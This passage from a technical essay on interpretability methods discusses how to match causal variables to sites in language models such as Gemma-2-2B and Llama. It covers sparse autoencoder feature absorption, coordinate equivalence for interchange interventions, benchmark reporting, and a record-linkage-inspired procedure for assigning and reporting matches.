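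*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) measured this ratio in Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. For features related to the same biological process, the ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. Across eight groups of three, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the individual effects in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as redundancy. The features may well carry overlapping information, but if they could replace each other, the ratio would have been above 1. Ratios below 1 fit better with features that the network partly needs together, or with a measure of effect that levels off as the damage grows.

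### How many features does one concept have?

Sparse autoencoders make this problem common because their training can reward them for dividing a concept, such as "starts with S", among features for particular words. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose the word "short" has an activation of 3 for "starts with S" and 4 for everything else about the word, in perpendicular directions. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, two separate features incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature in the combined direction incurs only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and reconstructs the activations equally well. If the autoencoder instead limits the number of active features, the combined feature counts as one instead of two.

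Training favors a feature for the word "short" that also encodes its first letter. The general "starts with S" feature then becomes "starts with S, except for short", which researchers call feature absorption. In feature splitting, a broad feature such as "mathematics" breaks up into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry".

Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five runs per method. They also tried a penalty that discourages features with similar directions from sharing a concept across different inputs.

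| | Features per first-letter concept | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| With the added penalty | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |

The penalty clearly reduced absorption, but the ranges for the number of features overlap.

Splitting appears to be the norm in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whereas the figure of 1.10 suggests that it is rare. The team generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most autoencoder features tracked only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. When the team trained classifiers that could use only k features, accuracy generally leveled off at about k = 10, though for one common type of autoencoder it was still rising at k = 50.

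The two studies used different concepts and autoencoders, and they also counted features differently. The first-letter measure counts an additional feature only if it improves classification significantly, while the other study kept adding features until the improvement stopped. The number of features per concept therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how they were counted.

Neither count measures how the features work together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as a broad feature becoming a union of narrower features with almost no overlap, so the split is by context. Absorption is similar, because the general feature is inactive on exactly the inputs where the specific one is active in its place. Suppose the base word is "table" and the source word is "short". Swapping only the general feature copies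 a 0 into the base and changes nothing, so a researcher has to swap the "short" feature too. Features that tend to be active together, which the same paper calls a feature family, could be copies or a joint code.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues also tested how features affect the output. Increasing the top feature for one concept often changed unrelated concepts, even though the feature tracked only that one. When they increased two features for different concepts together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Running this test on several features for the *same* concept would help show whether they form a joint code.

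### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

If a variable is spread over a group of features, two searches may describe the same group in different coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger prove which changes of coordinates are always harmless. They divide the features into blocks, one for each high-level variable, and consider interventions that set whole blocks at once.

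Two kinds of change, alone or combined, preserve every abstraction built on the blocks. A researcher can apply any invertible function inside each block, and can then move the coordinates to new positions, as long as the assignment of variables moves with them. If the new coordinates are $T(x)$, the harmless changes are those of the form

$$T = \sigma \circ D,$$

where D acts separately inside each block and σ rearranges the coordinates. This is the largest class with such a guarantee, because every other invertible change breaks at least one abstraction.

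Changes in this class are harmless because we can still read a variable by undoing σ and D for its block and then applying the old value map. Setting the old block to a constant also corresponds to setting the new block to a constant.

The proof of the converse uses an abstraction in which each high-level variable is the full content of one block. If T preserves this abstraction, each old block must be computable from a single new block, so T can't have mixed the blocks.

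A small XOR example shows what mixing does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two bits, each with its own high-level variable, and change the coordinates to

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2,$$

where ⊕ stands for XOR. This loses no information, since $x_1 = y_1 \oplus y_2$. But $x_1$ now depends on both new coordinates, and $x_2$ also needs $y_2$, so the two variables no longer have separate sites. Setting $x_1$ to 0 has also become a different kind of operation. In the new coordinates it means "make $y_1$ equal to whatever $y_2$ is", which isn't a constant.

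An interchange intervention fails for the same reason. Let the base be $(x_1, x_2) = (0, 0)$ and the source $(1, 1)$. In the new coordinates, these are $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Copying $x_1$ from the source should give $x_1 = 1$, but copying $y_1$ changes nothing because it is 0 in both.

A change outside the class can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose four bits form the blocks $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$, and the high-level variables are $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_3 \oplus x_4$. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_2 \oplus x_3$ mixes the blocks but preserves both variables. In the first, $x_3$ appears twice and cancels out, and the second is unchanged because $x_3$ and $x_4$ stay the same. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), and the first variable is 1 both times. So when two reports differ by a change outside the class, a researcher still has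 to check whether the change affects the variables in question.

### Moving an intervention between networks

Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small autoencoders, networks that compress an observation into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They generated each observation from two pairs of numbers, $(s_1, u_1)$ and $(s_2, u_2)$. Each autoencoder had two blocks of two coordinates, and the high-level model contained only $s_1$ and $s_2$.

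The team chose one autoencoder as a reference and trained ten others independently. To change $s_1$, they moved the reference network's block to the nearest point with the new value. They then translated this edit into each other network's coordinates, using a linear map (plus a constant) fitted to observations that both networks had encoded. Finally, they compared each network's output with the observation that the new $s_1$ should produce.

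The error was at most 1.2% of the variance in the observations, compared with about 0.8% when the same networks reconstructed observations without any edit. The edits transferred well, but they were tested on only four of the ten additional networks. The other six had reconstruction errors of about 10%, and the team had excluded them before testing any edits.

Both the theorem and the experiment take the blocks as given. The autoencoders' design divided the coordinates into two blocks of the right size, and labeled examples showed which block carried which variable. In a language model, the hard part is finding which ten of 65,536 features belong together, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

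### When two reported subspaces are the same

For DAS, it is simple to check whether two reports differ only in their coordinates. If $R_k$ contains the k directions of a subspace, the swap adds $P(h_s - h_b)$ to the base, where $P = R_k^{\top}R_k$. Rotating the directions inside the subspace replaces $R_k$ with $QR_k$, where Q is a k-by-k rotation, and

$$(QR_k)^{\top}(QR_k) = R_k^{\top}Q^{\top}QR_k = R_k^{\top}R_k.$$

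Rotating the basis within a subspace changes neither its projection matrix P nor the result of any swap. Two runs of DAS can therefore return matrices that look very different but describe the same site, so researchers should compare their projections. One measure of overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces is $\mathrm{tr}(P_1P_2)/k$. It is 1 if they are identical and averages k/d for random subspaces of a d-dimensional layer, or about 0.06 for 128-dimensional subspaces in Gemma-2-2B.

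Two subspaces with an overlap below 1 can still match the variable equally well. If they differ only in perpendicular directions along which activations are constant on every input, like the dormant unit in the small network earlier, swapping either subspace between ordinary inputs has the same effect.

The table applies the same reasoning to other differences between two reports on one network.

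| Difference between the reports | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Different axes for the same subspace | Same alignment |
| Renamed values, such as 1 for "unequal" instead of "equal" | Same alignment |
| Same blocks in a different order, each with its own variable | Same alignment |
| Same two blocks with their variables exchanged | Real disagreement |
| Same total space, divided differently between two variables | Real disagreement, unless the difference cancels out |
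| Same way of reading a variable, but different coordinates held fixed during the swap | Disagreement about interventions |
| Sites in different layers | Both may be right |

The 20-degree network is an example of one space divided in two ways. Its two neurons and the rotated coordinates span the same plane, but only the rotated coordinates separate p from q.

Disagreements about what a swap holds fixed are easier to overlook. In the XOR example, $y_2$ always equals $x_2$, so two researchers would read the same value from either. But changing $y_2$ while holding $y_1$ fixed also changes $x_1$, which a swap of $x_2$ would hold fixed. Rotations avoid this problem because they always hold fixed the coordinates perpendicular to the subspace. With other alignment maps, a researcher has to report the whole map, not just the part that reads the variable.

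Sites in different layers, such as the two locations for the answer letter in Gemma-2-2B, aren't related by a change of coordinates within one layer. To test how they are connected, a researcher can swap the earlier site while holding the later one at its base value. If the answer stays the same, the earlier site's effect passes through the later one, and the two reports describe stages of one path. If the answer changes, at least part of the effect takes another route.

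## What the cases share, and how to assign and report a match

Sorting out coordinates removes some disagreements between alignments, but others remain, and researchers still have to decide what to report. The table compares how researchers in both fields have made that decision.

| Case | Items matched | Evidence | Can items stay unmatched? | Matched jointly? | How ambiguity is reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
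| Exhaustive search of XOR networks | Variables and groups of neurons | IIA on all pairs of inputs | Neurons only | Partly, since swaps test one variable at a time | Count of all perfect alignments |
| DAS on hierarchical equality | Variables and subspaces | IIA | Dimensions only | Yes | Best of three runs |
| PLOT on Gemma-2-2B | Variables and layers, then smaller sites | Effects of swaps on the output | Sites only | Yes | Averages over five runs, with most chosen sites from one run |
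| Graph of consistent inputs | One variable and one site | Swaps in both directions | Inputs can stay outside every group | No | Groups of inputs on which the match holds |
| Fellegi–Sunter rule | Records | Likelihood ratio | Yes | No | Possible links, which clerks review |
| Sadinle's method | Records | Likelihood ratio and a one-to-one rule | Yes | Yes | Probability of each matching, with some records undecided |
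| Probabilistic mappings | Columns | Scores from a matching tool | Yes | Yes | Probability of each mapping and each answer |
| Ten best mappings | Form fields | Similarity scores | Yes | Yes | Share of mappings that contain each pair |
| Matcher with two search settings | Columns | Confidence and agreement | Yes | No | A stronger model decides disputed columns |

The database methods all allow an item to have no partner, whereas the network methods always assign a variable to some site, even if the match is poor. This is probably because database researchers expect two files to overlap only partly, while a variable without a site looks like a failed hypothesis to the interpretability researcher who proposed it. It is also a finding about the network.

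Interpretability researchers can run new experiments, so the best approach is probably to keep several alignments, as the database methods do, and then use interventions to rule some out.

### What a claim requires

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers should state three things when they make a claim about a network's internals. The estimand is the exact quantity they want to know. The intervention class is the set of changes to the network that they consider. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. For an alignment, the estimand could be the accuracy of swaps on a stated kind of input pair, the intervention class could be swaps of rotated subspaces in one layer, and the equivalence class could be all the alignments that passed the test.

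A successful swap shows that changing a site is enough to change the answer, but not that the site is necessary or that no other site would work. To claim that a site is unique, a researcher also has to rule out the alternatives within a stated class.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. They counted an IIA from DAS as evidence about the effect of an intervention, and words like "encodes" and "the circuit" as stronger claims about how the network works. By this standard, the wording went beyond the evidence in about 53% of cases, and the rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere.

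That number is rough. A language model assigned the labels, and the same model flagged only 42% when the team reran it through an automated pipeline. Seven models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. Many researchers may also use "encodes" as shorthand, and Joshi and colleagues stress that the rate doesn't show the findings are wrong. Still, researchers can easily write "swapping this subspace gave the predicted answer in 88% of pairs" instead of "this subspace encodes the answer pointer".

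How precisely a researcher needs to identify a site depends on what the site will be used for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require identifying only the right subspace, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinates within it.

### What benchmarks ask for

Participants in the MIB benchmark submit an alignment, including code that picks the token positions. The organizers test it on private inputs, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. According to Mueller and colleagues, the leaderboard averages the results over layers, token positions and kinds of source input.

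Participants in MIB and the 2025 competition based on it are not asked to report other alignments that scored equally well, the variation between runs, or the score on an untrained network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* acknowledges this gap. It warns that a non-linear map may itself learn the variable, and calls for more controls to rule this out.

Averaging over kinds of source also hides useful information. MIB tests the answer pointer (the position of the right choice) with three kinds of source. The table shows what three idealized sites would score if we tested each as the pointer's site.

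| The site carries | Only the order changes | Only the letters change | Both change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer pointer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The answer letter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Nothing the network uses | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% |

A site for the wrong variable and a site with no effect have the same average, but their separate scores clearly differ. MIB already computes those scores before averaging, so publishing them would take almost no extra work.

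Mueller and colleagues found a real example of this problem in two-digit addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, they seemed to have located the carry at the last token in the middle layers. But they had chosen sources for which the carry and the tens digit of the answer always changed together, so the site probably held the tens digit. When they used random sources, the match failed completely.

Scoring rules differ too. According to Chang and colleagues, MIB counts a swap as successful if the expected letter appears after a space anywhere in the model's continuation. They consider this too lenient and require the most likely next token to be the letter itself. Scores from the two projects are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same task and model.

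### A procedure for assigning variables

The following procedure is a synthesis of methods from both fields. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Fix the candidates.** Before looking at any scores, write down the layers, token positions, subspace sizes and class of alignment maps that the search may use.
2. **Measure the score where no match exists.** Run the whole search on untrained copies of the network and, if possible, on trained networks that lack the variable. Use the results to set a minimum score.
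3. **Test sensitivity and invariance separately.** Use new inputs, and report each kind of source separately.
4. **Match the variables jointly.** Allow both sites and variables to stay unmatched, and allow two variables to share a site unless a test has ruled this out.
5. **Repeat the search.** Vary the random seed, the sample of inputs and the method. Keep every alignment that passes, even if another one scores slightly higher.
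6. **Merge equivalent alignments.** Combine those that differ only in coordinates, or that predict the same result for every permitted intervention.
7. **Separate the rest.** Find interventions for which the remaining alignments predict different outputs, and run them. Add some random interventions in case all the alignments share a mistake.
8. **Give a verdict.** For each variable and site, report a link, a possible link or a non-link.

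The order of some steps matters. If a researcher picks the class of maps after seeing the results, the minimum score from step 2 no longer applies, because a more flexible map would also have scored higher on the untrained copies. Merging descriptions of the same site has to come before the last tests, because no experiment can distinguish them. Merging also prevents a researcher from counting ten runs that found one subspace as ten independent alternatives.

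The repetition in step 5 shows how much the choice varies, but a stable choice can still be wrong, as with forced transport in Gemma. Researchers should therefore apply the minimum score before checking stability.

For networks, the verdict is "link" when a site clears the minimum score on every kind of pair and passes the tests that could have exposed a competing explanation. It is "possible link" when the site's score is too close to the minimum to call, or when the remaining alignments give different results for the site and nobody has run the test that would decide between them. It is "non-link" when the site clearly fails. Each verdict concerns one variable and one site, so a variable can have several links, for example when several sites hold copies of it. An assignment isn't underdetermined just because it has more than one site.

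### The answer pointer in Gemma-2-2B

Chang and colleagues' search for the answer pointer is a good test of this procedure because they report which layer each method chose. The table shows the results for one random seed.

| Search | Layer chosen |
|---|---|
| Two-stage PLOT, own coordinates or PCA | 17 |
| Two-stage PLOT with cosine similarity | 19 |
| Two-stage PLOT with the size of the change as signature | 18 |
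| Two-stage PLOT with direct IIA | 18 |
| Learned mask over neurons or principal components | 17 |
| Learned mask over sparse autoencoder features | 20 |
| PLOT-guided DAS | 17 |
| Full DAS | 17 |
| One-stage PLOT, PCA | 14, 17, 20, 21 and 23 together |
| One-stage PLOT, own coordinates | 5 |

The choice also depends on the seed, since unbalanced transport selected layer 17 with some seeds and layer 19 with others. Gemma's weights were the same in every run and swapping a whole layer involves no training, so the difference must come from the sampled pairs.

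Most of the methods therefore point to layers 17 to 20. The layer 5 result probably came from a failed search, since one-stage PLOT in the network's own coordinates did poorly on the pointer and varied widely between runs.

The differences among the other layers may mean very little. The winning layers' scores differed by at most 0.09, which is within the margin of about 0.10 that the bound from Asiaee's paper gives for 200 calibration pairs. PLOT also swaps only six of the 26 layers for each variable, so a layer can lose without being tested. Publishing every layer's score would show whether layers 17 to 20 are nearly tied.

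A report on a match should list the alternatives that the tests did not rule out, where they disagree, the predictions they share, the inputs covered and the tests not run. Based on the results of Chang and colleagues and of Mueller and colleagues, a report for the answer pointer could look like this.

| Entry | Answer pointer in Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|
| Candidates and maps | Last-token activations in 26 layers, divided by coordinates, principal components, autoencoder features or learned rotations |
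| Score without a match | 0 for a site with no effect, on pairs that change the pointer; unknown for the same search on an untrained copy |
| Surviving alternatives | Sites at the last token in layers 17, 18, 19 and 20; an earlier site at the token of the correct letter |
| Where they disagree | Which layers the pointer passes through, and whether a later site still controls the answer after a swap at an earlier one |
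| Shared predictions | If the source has the right color in a different position, swapping any one site makes Gemma choose the letter at that position. This worked in about 70–92% of pairs at the last token, depending on the method |
| Inputs covered | Four-choice questions about colors, for pairs in which Gemma answers both prompts correctly |
| Tests not run | Swaps at two layers at once; the same search on untrained copies; separate invariance scores for each of the sites found |
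| Verdict | Possible link for each of the surviving sites |

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues found the pointer at the correct letter's token in the middle layers, and then at the last token. Chang and colleagues searched only the last token, so they couldn't have found the earlier site.

MIB also provides some evidence of invariance. Its best DAS alignment for the pointer averaged 93% over the three kinds of source. If the three kinds count equally, the alignment must have scored at least 79% on each, including sources that change only the letters. But this alignment had 16 dimensions and may not be the site that Chang and colleagues found with 32 or 256. The lenient scoring may also have raised the figure.

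An engineer who only wants Gemma to choose a different position could already use the shared prediction, preferably at the site with the highest accuracy. Someone who wants to describe how Gemma answers the question needs to know how the layers are related.

### One pointer carried forward or several rivals

Papers that report different layers may all be right, because a value in the residual stream remains available until a later layer changes or removes it. If Gemma has the pointer at the last token by layer 17 and doesn't look up the letter until after layer 20, a search could find the pointer at any layer from 17 to 20.

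Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar pattern. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions like "what month is six months after August?" They ran DAS at the last token after every attention and MLP block. The offset ("six") arrives there at layer 15. They could swap the starting month with almost 100% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18, but accuracy was about 80 points lower right after it. They could swap the resulting month from right after that MLP onward. They infer that the MLP combines the two inputs, and that the model then no longer keeps those inputs in a form that can be swapped cleanly.

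If the same thing happens in Gemma, the pointer should have high scores in a block of neighboring layers, followed by a drop once the model has looked up the letter. The timing looks plausible, since the answer letter appears in layers 20 to 24 in the searches. However, a block of high scores doesn't prove that the pointer persists across those layers, because the sites could affect the answer by separate routes.

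A researcher can tell these explanations apart by intervening at two layers in the same run. Suppose the base has the right color in position 1 and its choices are labeled A to D. Two sources use the same letters, but one has the right color in position 2 and the other in position 3. The table shows the expected answers for a subspace in layer 17 and another in layer 19.

| Intervention | One pointer carried forward | Separate routes |
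|---|---|---|
| Swap layer 17 from the position-2 source | B | B |
| Swap layer 19 from the position-2 source | B | B |
| Swap layer 17 from the position-2 source and hold layer 19 at its base value | A | B |
| Swap layer 17 from the position-2 source and layer 19 from the position-3 source | C | B or C, depending on which route is stronger |

Researchers already run the tests in the first two rows, but these tests can't distinguish between the explanations. The third row applies the earlier test for sites in different layers. If the pointer passes through the later subspace, holding that subspace fixed should undo the swap. The fourth row is a useful check because the predicted result is a new answer rather than no change.

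The intervention in layer 19 has to be limited to a subspace. No later token uses the last token's activations before Gemma gives its answer, so any effect of layer 17 at that token has to pass through layer 19 at the same token. Restoring all of layer 19 would then bring back the answer A under both explanations. A large subspace could have nearly the same problem, so the researcher should also try restoring a random subspace of the same size.

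If the answer in the third row is B, the layer-17 swap acts at least partly through something outside the layer-19 subspace. That subspace could be a rival or a fragment of the pointer. The researcher can repeat the test with larger subspaces in layer 19 and see whether the swap's effect disappears before random subspaces also start to block it.

An answer of A could also mean that the layer-19 site carries the answer letter, since that would undo the swap too. To rule this out, the researcher can swap in the layer-19 site from a source that differs only in its letters. The answer stays the same if the site carries the pointer, but Gemma should give the source's letter if the site carries the letter.

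If the results support persistence and the sites pass the other tests, the verdict for both layers becomes "link", and the report can state that the pointer is present at the last token from layer 17 to layer 19. If the results support separate routes, the causal model with a single pointer is probably too simple for these layers.

### What the procedure costs

Repeating the search takes most of the time. Five runs on Gemma and one on each of 20 untrained copies would take about 212 hours with full DAS, or 10.5 hours with PLOT-guided DAS, at the speeds Chang and colleagues report for an A40 GPU. These estimates assume that a run on an untrained copy takes as long as a run on the trained model.

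But the guided version can't find a variable that PLOT missed, so a reasonable compromise is to run full DAS once and use the guided version for the repetitions. The untrained copies need the guided version too, since a minimum score from one kind of search doesn't apply to the other.

The tests that distinguish between alternative matches take much less compute. The four interventions in the persistence table require no training once the subspaces exist. With 200 sets of inputs, they take 800 runs with an intervention, plus the ordinary runs that provide the base and source values. For the answer pointer, these tests would probably be more informative than another five searches for the best layer.

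A researcher can also stop early if all the surviving alignments agree about the planned intervention. A claim about how the network works requires completing more of the procedure, and a safety guarantee would require the most.

### Working without known matches

A more fundamental objection is that the verdicts come from record linkage, where researchers can often check some links by hand. In a language model, almost nobody knows a right site in advance, so researchers can't estimate m (how often the right site passes a test) or calculate a trustworthy probability for any match.

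This objection is largely correct, but some conclusions don't require knowing m. Since m can't exceed 1, the likelihood ratio for passing can't exceed 1/u, where u is the probability that a wrong site passes. In the earlier example with 48 candidates, a wrong site passed all three tests with probability 0.012, so the ratio is at most 83 and the probability that a passing site is the right one is at most 0.64. Under the losses in that example, a link required a probability of 0.9, so passing these tests couldn't justify one, whatever the value of m.

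By the same calculation, a probability of 0.9 with 48 candidates requires a ratio of at least 423, so a wrong site may pass at most once in 423 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, a researcher would need to test about 1,270 independent wrong sites and find that none pass. Testing that many random subspaces is feasible because they require no training. Near misses and the winners of searches on untrained networks are more relevant comparisons, but testing that many of them is much harder.

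A researcher can also use wrong sites to control the false-link rate μ, which depends only on u. The share of right sites that the procedure rejects, λ, depends on m and remains unknown. Without known matches, it is therefore safer to use "possible link" freely and reserve "non-link" for sites that fail badly on several kinds of pairs.

If even u is uncertain, the report can leave out probabilities. The next researcher can still use the list of surviving alignments, the predictions they share and the interventions that would distinguish them. For the answer pointer, that researcher would know to start by swapping a subspace in layer 17 while holding one in layer 19 at its base value.
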